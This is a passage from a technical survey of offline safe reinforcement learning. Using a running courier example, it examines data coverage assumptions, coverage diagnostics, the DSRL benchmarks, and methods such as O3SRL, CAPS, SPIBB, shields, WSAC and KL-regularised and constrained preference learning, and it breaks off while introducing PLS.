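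If the data distribution includes only safe states and some safe policy can stay within it, Li, Misra and colleagues prove that the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The guarantee also needs two technical conditions:

- The reward a policy could gain by leaving the data slightly must shrink to zero as the amount of leaving does. The best policy that stays within the data must also have a finite concentrability coefficient.
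- The algorithm must be pessimistic enough. To limit departures from the data to a small amount δ, it has to allow for rewards outside the data as low as −(K/δ + 2), where K is the most a policy could gain by leaving.

For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K is at most 200. With δ = 0.01, the algorithm may therefore have to handle rewards of about −20,000. VI-LCB and several other algorithms can do this with suitable settings.

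A courier's log with only road trips satisfies the safety conditions. The learner stays on the road under any reward function, even one that gives the shortcut a high reward. It earns 0.6, but it can't learn from this log how to earn the 0.7 that the cost limit allows.

The cautious courier's log doesn't satisfy them, because it includes the shortcut. With enough data and no cost labels, the learner would take the shortcut on every delivery. Li, Misra and colleagues suggest filtering out unsafe states first. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost from a safe RL benchmark and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. Their results were comparable to those of the best specialised algorithm for each task. Costs were generally low, except in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

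This kind of filtering can be dangerous when harm is random. If one shortcut trip in 100 is harmful, removing the harmful trips leaves the other 99 in the log. The data still cover the shortcut, which now appears perfectly safe. To avoid this, the user would have to remove every shortcut trip, which requires knowing that the shortcut is dangerous.

How well a learner performs with wrong rewards also depends on how people collected the data. In the robot datasets where learners did best with wrong rewards, recording stopped when the robot fell, so longer trajectories were usually better. Performance with wrong rewards was worse on more varied data. On hopping data from an expert, ATAC scored about 111 with either the true or the reversed rewards. On data from a mixture of policies, it scored about 101 with the true rewards and 48 with the reversed ones. Broader coverage gives a learner more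 policies to choose from, which helps if the rewards are correct but can lead it to a worse policy if they are wrong.

### Collecting data for every reward

If the learner can collect its own data, it can prepare for every multiplier. In reward-free exploration, it explores without seeing any rewards, then has to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. In reward-agnostic exploration, the reward function comes from a limited list fixed in advance, such as the reward functions given by a grid of multipliers.

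*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) compares how many episodes these tasks need. The last column uses S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Rewards | Year of result | Episodes sufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2020 | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 10¹⁷ |
| Any | 2021 | H³S²A/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
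| Limited list | 2024 | H³SA/ε² + H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε | 10¹⁹ |
| Limited list | 2026 | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 10¹⁰ |

Ridel and Cohen prove that the 2021 result is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. Preparing for every reward function therefore takes about S times as much data as preparing for one.

For a limited list, the first term in both bounds is also the best possible, but the second term is larger unless ε is very small. In this example, ε must be below 10⁻¹² in the 2024 bound and below 0.001 in the 2026 bound for the first term to be larger. At ε = 0.1, the limited list offers no advantage over the 2021 bound for arbitrary rewards.

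Ridel and Cohen also explain why one exploration policy can cover all the others. They choose the policy whose occupancy measure μ maximises the sum of log μ(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. Since the logarithm falls steeply near zero, this policy avoids giving any available action a probability close to zero. For every policy π, the ratios d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a) add up to at most S × A × H. For the courier, the best exploration policy is to toss a coin, and the ratios add up to 2 for every policy.

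Choosing the route by coin toss has an expected cost of 0.5, twice the courier's limit. If exploration must also stay within the limit, the courier can take the shortcut at most a quarter of the time, and C_all rises from 2 to 4, still far below the cautious log's 100.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) describes a method called SWEET that explores under a limit on expected cost in every episode. It starts from a policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. After each round, it updates its model of the environment and finds the policies whose estimated cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the limit. It then follows the one it is most uncertain about. With high probability, SWEET stays within the limit throughout exploration and can then find a near-optimal policy for any reward function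 under any new cost limit that some policy meets by a large enough margin.

SWEET can learn about an unsafe policy by mixing a small share of it with the safe starting policy, because the mixture can still meet a limit on average cost. Huang and colleagues prove that once the model is accurate for all the policies that meet the limit, it is also accurate for those that don't, although the error can be larger by a factor that depends on how far the starting policy's average cost is below the limit. Mixing wouldn't work if every delivery had to stay within the limit, because the courier could never try the shortcut.

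The claim of "nearly no additional" data depends on treating the spare cost as a constant. In the tabular bound, the main term grows with the inverse square of the spare cost if the limit applies only to exploration, and with the inverse fourth power if a similar limit also applies to the final policy. With the courier's 0.25 to spare, these factors are 16 and 256.

An operator who is still collecting data can improve coverage without a special algorithm. If the cautious courier took the shortcut on 5% of deliveries instead of 1%, the coefficient of the quarter mixture would fall from 25 to 5, and the expected cost would be 0.05, only a fifth of the limit.

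## Whether the assumption can be checked, and how learners perform

An operator can improve coverage by collecting more data, but first has to find out that coverage is poor. Calculating C*, the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy, would require knowing the policy the learner is trying to find.

In general, no test of the log can determine C*. If a courier has always taken the road and never the shortcut, the log looks the same whichever route is better. Yet, ignoring the cost limit, C* is 1 if the road is better and infinite if the shortcut is.

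A cost limit adds another unknown, because the best permitted policy depends on the shortcut's true cost. In the cautious courier's log, 1% of trips use the shortcut. For that log, the best permitted policy's coefficient is 50 if the shortcut costs 0.5 on average, 25 if it costs 1, and 5 if it costs 5.

C_all avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on which policy is best. In a one-step problem, a user can estimate C_all by counting how often the rarest action appears. In a longer task, the user also needs to know where every action leads, and can't learn this from the log for an action that nobody took.

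### Checking the learned policy instead

Steier suggests measuring how well the data cover the policy that the learner returned. The user has that policy, so the check is possible, but a pessimistic learner tends to pass it whether or not C* is small. For example, if the log contains only road trips, VI-LCB returns "always the road", which passes easily even if the shortcut is much better.

The main diagnostic estimates the density ratio between the policy's visits and the data. The user simulates the policy in a learned model of the environment, then trains a classifier to tell simulated state–action pairs from logged ones. With equal numbers of each, a pair that the classifier attributes to the policy with probability p has an estimated ratio of p/(1 − p). These ratios serve as weights w on the logged records, and they give an effective sample size:

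ESS = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative about the policy as the weighted log. If a few records have very large weights, the ESS is much smaller than the number of records in the log.

Ridge leverage scores measure coverage of features instead. If X is the table of all the logged feature vectors, the score of a record with features x is

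xᵀ(XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹x

where ρ is a small positive constant and I is the identity matrix. A score near 1 means that hardly any other record has similar features. When each action has its own feature and ρ = 1, a record of an action that appears m times scores 1/(m + 1).

Steier combines these measures into a test with three thresholds. The table shows this test applied to the quarter mixture, using two possible logs of 300 deliveries by the cautious courier.

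| Measure | Required | Log with four shortcut trips | Log with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | At least 200 | 57 | 300 |
| 99th percentile of weights | At most 30 | 19 | 0.75 |
| 95th percentile of leverage scores | At most 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The log with no information about the shortcut passes the test, while the more informative one fails. About one in 20 logs of this length has no shortcut trips. The test gives the wrong result because it summarises only the logged records, and an action missing from the log has no record that could receive a high weight or leverage score.

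Two small changes would catch this case. The user could check the average weight, which should be about 1 but is 0.75 in the second log because a quarter of the policy's trips have no counterpart in the data. The user could also calculate leverage scores for the actions the policy would take, and the shortcut would then score 1.

Other problems are harder to fix:

- The 99th percentile ignores the largest 1% of weights, which may belong to the only records of a dangerous action.
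- Leverage scores add up to at most the number of features d, so fewer than 2d records can score above 0.5. In a log with more than 40d records, that is less than 5% of them, and the leverage test can't fail. For the courier's two routes, any log of more than 80 deliveries passes.
- The density ratios depend on a learned model, which is least reliable where there are few data.
- None of the measures uses the recorded costs, so a log can pass even if it contains no examples of a rare harm.

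Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults, and lists rigorous confidence intervals for coverage estimates in large problems as an open question. In a worked example that appears to be illustrative, 5,000 episodes of random movement on a grid fail the test with an effective sample size of 74. The log passes after the user adds 200 episodes collected by running a slightly randomised version of the learned policy, but an offline learner can't collect new episodes.

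Large problems also require assumptions about the function class, such as Bellman completeness. To test these, Steier fits value functions backwards from the last step and measures how far they are from their update targets on new data. The function class passes if the average squared error is small. But random transitions produce errors even for the correct value function, so a function class that satisfies the assumptions can still fail.

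### Choosing settings without online trials

A user could skip the coverage tests and estimate the learned policy's cost by off-policy evaluation (OPE), but OPE methods have settings of their own. Users of importance weighting, for example, often cap large weights so that a few records don't dominate the estimate. For the policy "always the shortcut", each of the cautious courier's shortcut trips should have a weight of 100. With a cap of 20, the policy's estimated cost averages 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.25, although its true cost is 1. The user would need a better estimate of the cost to find out that the cap is too low.

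Offline RL algorithms have the same difficulty with hyperparameters, the settings that a user picks before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the pessimism. An oracle in a proof takes a dataset and a reward function and has no settings to choose. In practice, researchers often choose hyperparameters by running the trained policies in the environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that many papers report results after extensive online tuning of this kind, often without documenting it. They reserve "zero-shot" for training one policy offline and deploying it without any trials, which is the setting the oracle assumption describes.

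To measure how much the trials matter, they trained 20 policies with each of ten algorithms, drawing the settings at random from published ranges. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies, tries them one episode at a time and keeps the one that seems best. No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. The two strongest were ReBRAC, which ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of trials, and IQL, which did so on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never beat plain imitation outside the locomotion tasks, the kind their developers had originally tested them on.

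More trials sometimes led to a worse choice. Jackson and colleagues traced this to "distractor" policies, which have a lower average score than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always scores 0.7, and a distractor scores 1 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average of 0.6. After one episode of each, the user prefers the distractor half the time. With three such distractors, the user prefers one of them with probability 7/8.

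Under a safety limit, the trials themselves can cause harm. Trying "always the shortcut" for 20 deliveries has an expected cost of 20, but the limit allows only 5. Short trials also tend to miss rare harm.

Safe RL methods need tuning too. Chemingui and colleagues argue against fixing the Lagrange multiplier in advance because choosing it would normally require online trials, but their algorithm, O3SRL, is sensitive to other settings. In a task where a simulated drone must fly fast along a corridor, its average cost was 0.68 times the limit with the main settings. The cost rose to 1.95 times the limit when they spaced the candidate multipliers evenly, and to 3.72 times when they trained for 100 steps between multiplier updates instead of 10. A user with only a log could not have run these comparisons. They also used a larger batch size for four of the eight tasks, whereas Jackson and colleagues'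 definition requires a method to use the same range of settings on every dataset.

### How real logs break the assumptions

Perfect coverage isn't enough if the log violates the theorems' other assumptions, such as that its records are independent. If a courier keeps to one route all day, the deliveries aren't independent, but the effective sample size still counts every one, so it overstates how much information the log contains.

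Theorems also assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose roadworks raise the shortcut's average cost from 0.5 to 1.5 halfway through the log. The learner estimates the cost as 1 and takes the shortcut on a quarter of deliveries, so the true average cost per delivery is 0.375, above the permitted 0.25. More data from before the roadworks can make this worse. If it makes up nine-tenths of the log, the estimate is 0.6, the learner takes the shortcut on 42% of deliveries, and the true average is 0.625. The log's coverage of the two routes can be identical in both cases.

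Hidden causes, or confounders, are harder to handle. Steier gives the example of a doctor whose treatment choices depend partly on intuition that isn't recorded in the patient's chart. If whatever the doctor noticed also affects the outcome, standard OPE gives a biased estimate of the treatment's effect.

The same thing can happen in the courier example. Suppose the shortcut costs 0 on quiet days and 2 on busy days, and half of all days are quiet. The courier can see which kind of day it is, but the log doesn't record it. If the courier takes the shortcut only on quiet days, every logged shortcut trip has a cost of 0. The learner therefore estimates that the shortcut is free, and a longer log only makes that estimate look more certain. The learner then always takes the shortcut, at a true average cost of 1, four times the limit.

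Steier recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the user sets a bound on how much the hidden factor could matter and calculates the range of possible results. If the user knows that at least half of all days are quiet and that no trip costs more than 2, the shortcut's average cost is between 0 and 1. That range includes the limit, so the user can't tell whether "always the shortcut" is safe. The bound has to come from knowledge of the courier's habits, because the log doesn't record which days were quiet.

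### The DSRL datasets

Most experiments in offline safe RL use DSRL, a collection of datasets for 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to be as varied as possible. For each task, they trained several safe RL algorithms online while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They kept the policies fairly random to keep them exploring, and saved the trajectories produced during training. They then merged the trajectories and removed some of those whose total reward and cost were similar to many others. The full collection has about 75,000 trajectories.

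A real operator would rarely produce such a log. Suppose four couriers with cost limits of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 contribute equally to a dataset, and each takes the shortcut as often as their limit allows. Together they take it on 46% of deliveries, and the quarter mixture's coefficient is about 1.4, compared with 25 for the cautious courier's log. But collecting these data incurs an average cost of 0.46 per delivery, nearly twice the limit that the final policy has to meet. This is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital can't treat patients under unsafe limits to improve its dataset.

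Liu and colleagues also tested learning from less helpful data. They first removed the safe trajectories with the highest rewards, so the remaining high-reward examples were mostly risky. In the eight tasks later used for O3SRL, the learned policies then usually had high costs. Removing high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half of the data instead tended to make the policies safer. In another experiment, they relabelled up to 10% of high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, which imitates lucky or faulty records. Several algorithms did much worse, with lower rewards and higher costs.

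Liu and colleagues also trained a policy to copy only the trajectories that met the cost limit. Averaged over three limits, its cost stayed within the limit on 23 of the 29 robot tasks. The datasets evidently contain many safe trajectories to copy, so staying within the limit on DSRL doesn't by itself show that an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy. Algorithms based on estimated action values were less consistent, sometimes far too risky and sometimes far too cautious. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in estimated cost, the same explanation given in the CAPS paper.

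### How O3SRL and CAPS perform

Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on eight DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 5, which is stricter than the benchmark's usual limits of 10 to 80. They trained three policies per task, each with a different random seed, and ran each for 20 episodes. Costs in the table are multiples of the limit, followed by the standard deviation across seeds. The last column gives their later results with six seeds.

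| Task | Reward (normalised) | Cost, three seeds | Cost, six seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 0.25 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Car running | 0.96 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Drone running | 0.32 | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 0.74 ± 0.67 |
| Ant running | 0.33 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.17 ± 0.19 |
| Ball circling | 0.62 | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.26 ± 0.25 |
| Car circling | 0.66 | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.10 |
| Drone circling | 0.49 | 0.23 ± 0.34 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
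| Ant circling | 0.48 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |

O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the limit on all eight tasks. CAPS, the earlier method that filters actions by their estimated cost, was within the limit on six, as was FISOR. Imitating safe trajectories, which had worked well at the looser limits, was within it on only one. On seven further tasks with a limit of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six.

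At least one policy exceeded the cost limit even though the averages did not. Costs can't be negative, so three costs with an average of 0.68 can have a standard deviation of 1.18 only if two are about zero and the third is about 2.04. One of the three drone-running policies therefore had a cost of about twice the limit. The spread across six seeds also implies that at least one of those policies was over the limit.

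The reported six-seed average cost for drone circling, 0.02, is inconsistent with the earlier three-seed average of 0.23. Even if the three added seeds had zero cost, the six-seed average would be about 0.11. Chemingui and colleagues may have retrained the original seeds and obtained different costs.

These results are also weak evidence for O3SRL's theorem, because the tested version trains for only ten steps per round and returns the last policy, and the theorem covers neither choice. Training for 100 steps per round is closer to the full oracle call in the theorem, but it raised the average cost in drone circling from 0.23 to 4.87 times the limit. This may be because a well-trained policy jumps between extremes as the multiplier changes, and the algorithm keeps only the last policy. The multiplier also gets fewer updates when each round is longer.

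CAPS has results on all 38 tasks, and the version built on the offline algorithm IQL was safe on 34, compared with 19 for the best earlier method. But Chemingui and colleagues averaged each task's normalised cost over three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest limit and still count as safe. When they tested the limits separately, CAPS was safe on only 18 tasks at the strictest setting (a limit of 5 or 10, depending on the task), 28 when the limits doubled and 33 when they doubled again. In ant running, its cost averaged 0.90 times the limit over limits of 10, 20 and 40, but was 2.03 times the limit in the later comparison, which used a limit of 5.

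### Why a few seeds can't test the guarantee

The oracle's 1 − δ guarantee applies to the random draw of the dataset. Different seeds change the random numbers used in training but not the dataset, so even thousands of seeds would show only how reliable the algorithm is on that one dataset.

Three runs are also far too few to establish a low failure rate. An algorithm that fails 63% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a researcher would need 59 successes in a row, each on a newly collected dataset. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take 2,995. A simulator could generate that many datasets, but the result would apply only to that task and that way of collecting data.

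Benchmarks don't measure the suboptimality gap either, because the best permitted reward is usually unknown. DSRL's normalised reward compares a policy with the lowest and highest rewards observed in the task, whether or not they were earned within the safety limit. The results can still show that a gap is large. In drone running, a method called CDT earned a normalised reward of 0.58 within the limit, so O3SRL's gap there was probably at least 0.26.

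### Whether more data helps

In small problems with a finite C*, a thousand times as much data should reduce the guaranteed gap by a factor of about 32, but experiments with neural networks are less encouraging. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained three standard offline RL algorithms and an imitation method on datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions. The four simulated tasks included moving eight cubes with a robot arm and guiding a humanoid robot through a large maze. Even with a billion transitions, none of the methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cubes. Performance often stopped improving well short of full success. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them.

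Park and colleagues tried to rule out poor coverage as the cause. They generated the data with scripts that moved around or handled objects at random, and removed test goals that might require behaviour unlike anything in the data. They also showed that the same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects, using data from the same scripts. This last check is less convincing than it looks, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of objects. If each cube could be in ten places, two cubes would have 100 arrangements and eight would have 100 million. Other algorithms did much better with the same data, which is stronger evidence that coverage wasn't the cause.

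Those algorithms learn from a shorter chain of estimates. A standard algorithm updates the value of each state using its own estimate for the next state, so errors can accumulate over a long task. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the error over a 512-step task could reach 5.12. An algorithm that adds up 64 steps of recorded rewards before using an estimate needs only eight updates, so its error would be 0.08.

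Park and colleagues tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock, in which a correct action moves the learner forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. They used data that covered the whole task and varied the task's length from 256 to 4,096 steps. As the task got longer, the one-step algorithm's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. Even with good coverage and a very large dataset, then, a practical algorithm may not behave like an oracle, so the failure of standard algorithms on the robot tasks doesn't show that the data were inadequate.

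Shortening the horizon can create a different problem if the learner ignores everything after a fixed number of steps. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives an example in which a greedy action earns 1 at every step but leads to a large penalty at the end. With 11 greedy steps and a penalty of 100, the total is −89, while a patient policy gets 0. A learner that counts only the first 11 rewards chooses the greedy policy, however much data it has. The 64-step method avoids this mistake because it adds an estimate of what happens after the last recorded step.

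## Guarantees that ask less of the data

When the data can't support an oracle's guarantee, a weaker guarantee may be enough. Most alternatives compare the new policy with one already in use, such as the courier's own behaviour, instead of with the best possible policy.

### Doing no worse than a baseline

Safe policy improvement (SPI) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

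V(π̂) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ

where π_b is a baseline policy, usually the one that produced the data, and ζ is a small allowance. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider every environment consistent with the data and look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline. This improvement can't be negative, because the baseline is itself a candidate. However, finding the policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

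Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a much cheaper method called SPIBB:

1. Count the records of each state–action pair.
2. If a pair has fewer than N∧ records, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
3. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
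4. Recalculate the values and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

A one-step problem shows why copying helps. The improvement over the baseline is

V(π) − V(π_b) = sum over actions of (π(a) − π_b(a)) × r(a)

A copied action has the same probability under both policies, so its term is zero and its unknown reward doesn't matter. For longer tasks with S states and A actions, Laroche and colleagues prove the guarantee with

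ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √(2 ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)/N∧) − (estimated improvement)

This formula contains no concentrability coefficient. The user chooses N∧, and a higher value makes the guarantee tighter but leaves more of the baseline unchanged.

Suppose a courier has only ever taken the road. SPIBB copies the baseline's zero probability of taking the shortcut, so it returns a policy that always takes the road. The guarantee holds, but the policy earns 0.6 instead of the 0.7 that the cost limit allows. If the cautious courier's log contains too few shortcut trips, SPIBB returns that courier's behaviour, which earns 0.604.

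With δ = 5%, the formula guarantees an improvement once N∧ is about 1,040, which takes about 104,000 of the cautious courier's deliveries. But SPIBB's policy then takes the shortcut every time, at four times the permitted cost, because "safe" in SPI means only that the reward doesn't fall. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) extends the guarantee to several objectives by applying it to each one separately. For the courier, reward and cost rise together, so any other policy is worse than the current one on either reward or cost.

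SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital may not know. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves that the learner can estimate these probabilities from the logged data and still have a guarantee relative to the true baseline.

The theorem is too conservative to explain SPIBB's results. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 cells, where the baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. At one of their settings, N∧ = 20, the first term of ζ is about 128 for δ = 5%, although no return can exceed 1. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every state–action pair.

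Their experiments are better evidence, because each of the 100,000 runs used a newly generated dataset. On average, ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with very large datasets. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs averaged at or above the baseline, except when N∧ was low and there were only ten trajectories.

### Adding a shield

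A shield filters out dangerous actions before the learner chooses. Galesloot and colleagues compute one from the same dataset that SPIBB uses. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which are goals and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are.

For an action with N records, the method puts a margin of

√(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N))

around each estimated transition probability, where δ_T is δ divided by the total number of possible transitions. It then finds the worst-case chance, within these margins, of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices from then on. The shield permits the action only if this chance is above 1 − θ. SPIBB then improves a version of the baseline that uses only permitted actions.

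Suppose the shortcut can end in an accident and the road can't. With δ = 10% and θ = 20%, the shield blocks the shortcut until the log has at least 52 accident-free shortcut trips, which the cautious courier would need about 5,200 deliveries to record. The shield therefore treats an action with too little data as dangerous, whereas importance weighting estimated a cost of zero for a shortcut with no records. But a shield can only permit or block an action, so it can't limit the shortcut to a quarter of deliveries.

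With probability at least 1 − δ, every permitted action leaves at least a 1 − θ chance of staying safe. This guarantee doesn't limit the risk of the whole policy. If an action has a 5% chance of an accident and otherwise leads back to a state with a safe exit, the shield permits it at θ = 20%. A policy that takes it 20 times before leaving has a 64% chance of an accident. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

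The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. When a state has none, the practical version of the method allows the actions closest to the threshold, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments compared shielded and unshielded learners on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Shielding improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce, and the difference mostly disappeared with larger datasets. In a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded learners with little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

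Galesloot and colleagues judge safety partly by whether the average reward is negative. This is weak evidence, because a policy that usually reaches the goal can have a positive average reward even if it sometimes falls into a hole.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives a guarantee about the training data instead of the policy. The method scores each trajectory for safety, using a model trained on judgements of which of two short clips looks safer. It selects the trajectories with high scores and checks the selection against 200 randomly chosen trajectories, each labelled as within or over the cost limit. A policy then imitates the selected trajectories.

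With the paper's settings, there is at most a 10% chance that the method certifies a selection in which more than 25% of trajectories are unsafe. If it can't certify any selection, it reports this and falls back on an uncertified one. The 10% limit counts all draws of the labels, including those that produce no certificate, so more than 10% of the certificates issued could be wrong. If the method issued a certificate for only one draw in ten, all of those certificates could be wrong.

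The learned policies stayed within the cost limit on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the method certified its selection on only four. The certificate also does not bound the policy's cost, which Haroon and Fleming measure by running the policy.

### Improving on a reference in reward and cost

WSAC (Weighted Safe Actor-Critic) aims to match or improve on a reference policy in both reward and cost. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for large problems. In simplified form, it maximises

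V(π) − λ × max{V_c(π) − V_c(π_ref), 0}

where π_ref is the reference policy. The penalty applies only to cost above the reference's, and λ stays fixed at a high value. In each round, the learner considers value functions roughly consistent with the data. It picks one that makes the policy's reward look low compared with the reference and another that makes its cost look high, then improves the policy against both.

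With high probability, the loss of reward and the excess cost, both measured per step, are at most of order

C₂/((1 − γ)√n)

plus errors from optimisation and from the function classes. The cost bound has a further term, 1/((1 − γ)λ). Here C₂ is the square root of the average squared density ratio between the reference policy and the data, where the average is over the data. For the quarter mixture and the cautious courier's log, C₂ is √6.8, or about 2.6.

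WSAC needs function classes that contain the reward and cost value functions of every candidate policy, and a separate class that contains the reference policy's density ratio. It doesn't need Bellman completeness. If the reference policy is the behaviour policy, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the data automatically covers the reference policy.

But a courier who uses the cautious behaviour as the reference gains almost nothing, because taking the shortcut more often would increase the cost. To earn 0.7, the user would have to supply the quarter mixture as the reference, which requires already knowing the answer. WSAC is more useful in longer tasks where the reference policy makes mistakes that the learner can correct without extra cost.

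A high λ also makes optimisation harder. With γ = 0.99, limiting the last term to 0.01 requires λ = 10,000. The number of rounds in standard no-regret bounds grows with the square of the range of scores, and so with λ². With these values, reaching an optimisation error of 0.01 could take around 10¹⁶ rounds.

Wei and colleagues conjecture that methods that adjust a multiplier require all-policy coverage. DPDL, the 2022 method for small problems, is a counterexample, since it adjusts multipliers but only needs the data to cover the best permitted policy.

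In the paper's main experiment, WSAC was within the cost limit on all four tasks, but it didn't always improve on the data. In a task where a robot pushes a box, plain imitation was also within the limit and earned a normalised reward of 0.13, compared with WSAC's 0.07.

### Penalising distance from a reference

Regularisation, which penalises departures from a reference policy, can also keep a policy near the data. In KL regularisation, the penalty at each step is

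(1/η) × ln(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))

Its average over the policy's actions is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the action's value, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

With the cautious courier as the reference, the best policy depends on η as follows:

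| η | Share of shortcut trips | Reward before penalty | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.606 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.9% | 0.628 | 6.9 |
| 8.74 | 25% | 0.700 | 25 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.987 | 97 |

A strong penalty (a low η) makes the coverage requirement easy to meet but leaves little room for improvement. At η = 8.74, the best policy is the quarter mixture, which needs the same coverage as before. The penalty limits distance from the reference but does not limit cost, so the policy exceeds the cost limit at higher values of η.

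*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves that the amount of data needed for small problems can grow like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², where ε is the gap in the penalised objective. This is because the policy changes smoothly with the estimated values, which makes the gap proportional to the square of the estimation error.

Even when the penalised objective improves this quickly, the safety cost can improve much more slowly. Suppose η = 8.74 and the learner overestimates the shortcut's reward by 0.1. It then takes the shortcut on 44% of deliveries, so the cost is 0.19 above the limit, but the gap in the penalised objective is only 0.010. Halving the error cuts that gap by about three quarters, to 0.0023, but cuts the excess cost by only about half, to 0.09.

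Hao and colleagues give two algorithms. The simpler one doesn't use pessimism, and its bound contains the factor e^(ηH(H+1)), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for H = 10 and η = 1. Adding pessimism removes this factor and gives a requirement of about

η × H⁷ × S × A × C/ε

transitions. The best rate without a penalty is about H⁴ × S × C/ε². With H = 10, A = 10 and η = 1, and assuming equal coefficients, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below 0.0001. The two bounds also concern different objectives.

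Both algorithms need single-policy coverage of the best policy under the penalty. In small problems, the coverage coefficient is always finite if the reference policy produced the data. If it did not, the data must include every action that the reference policy might take in each state the best policy visits.

### Learning from preferences under a constraint

Developers of language models often use KL regularisation when they train a model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) add a constraint to this kind of training. They maximise one learned score, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of a second score above a minimum. The scores could represent safety and helpfulness, or the preferences of two groups of people.

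Each prompt is a one-step problem, and the best policy for any multiplier has an explicit formula, so the algorithm only has to search for the multiplier. As in the courier calculation, the gap grows with the square of errors in the first score but linearly with errors in the constrained score.

A cautious version raises the required minimum by the largest likely error in the second score. With probability at least 1 − δ, any policy it returns meets the original requirement. If it can't find a policy that meets the raised minimum, it returns none.

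These guarantees require broader coverage than KL-regularised Q-learning does. The reference policy must give every response some probability, and the compared responses must differ in every direction of the feature space. Both scores must also be linear in known features.

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a score, no matter how many are collected, because adding the same amount to every response's score changes no preference. The user has to calibrate the scale separately or require an improvement over the reference policy instead of a fixed minimum.

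Latham and Moharrami tested a version of their method on about 74,000 pairs of responses. It raised both average scores, and on new prompts it met the required minimum. But the scores came from the fitted models, so the test doesn't show that people would prefer the new policy's responses. Their main error bound also contains a factor of about e^(2B), where B limits the size of the models' parameters. B was about 116 in this experiment, which makes the factor about 10¹⁰⁰ and the bound too loose to be useful.

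### Correcting the policy after deployment

If some online trials are possible, the user can cautiously correct an offline policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PLS (Provably Lifetime Safe RL). PLS first trains a constrained decision transformer, a neural network that predicts logged actions from the history so far and the trajectory's total reward and cost. The user then requests a total reward and cost, and the network produces actions that went with such totals in the data.

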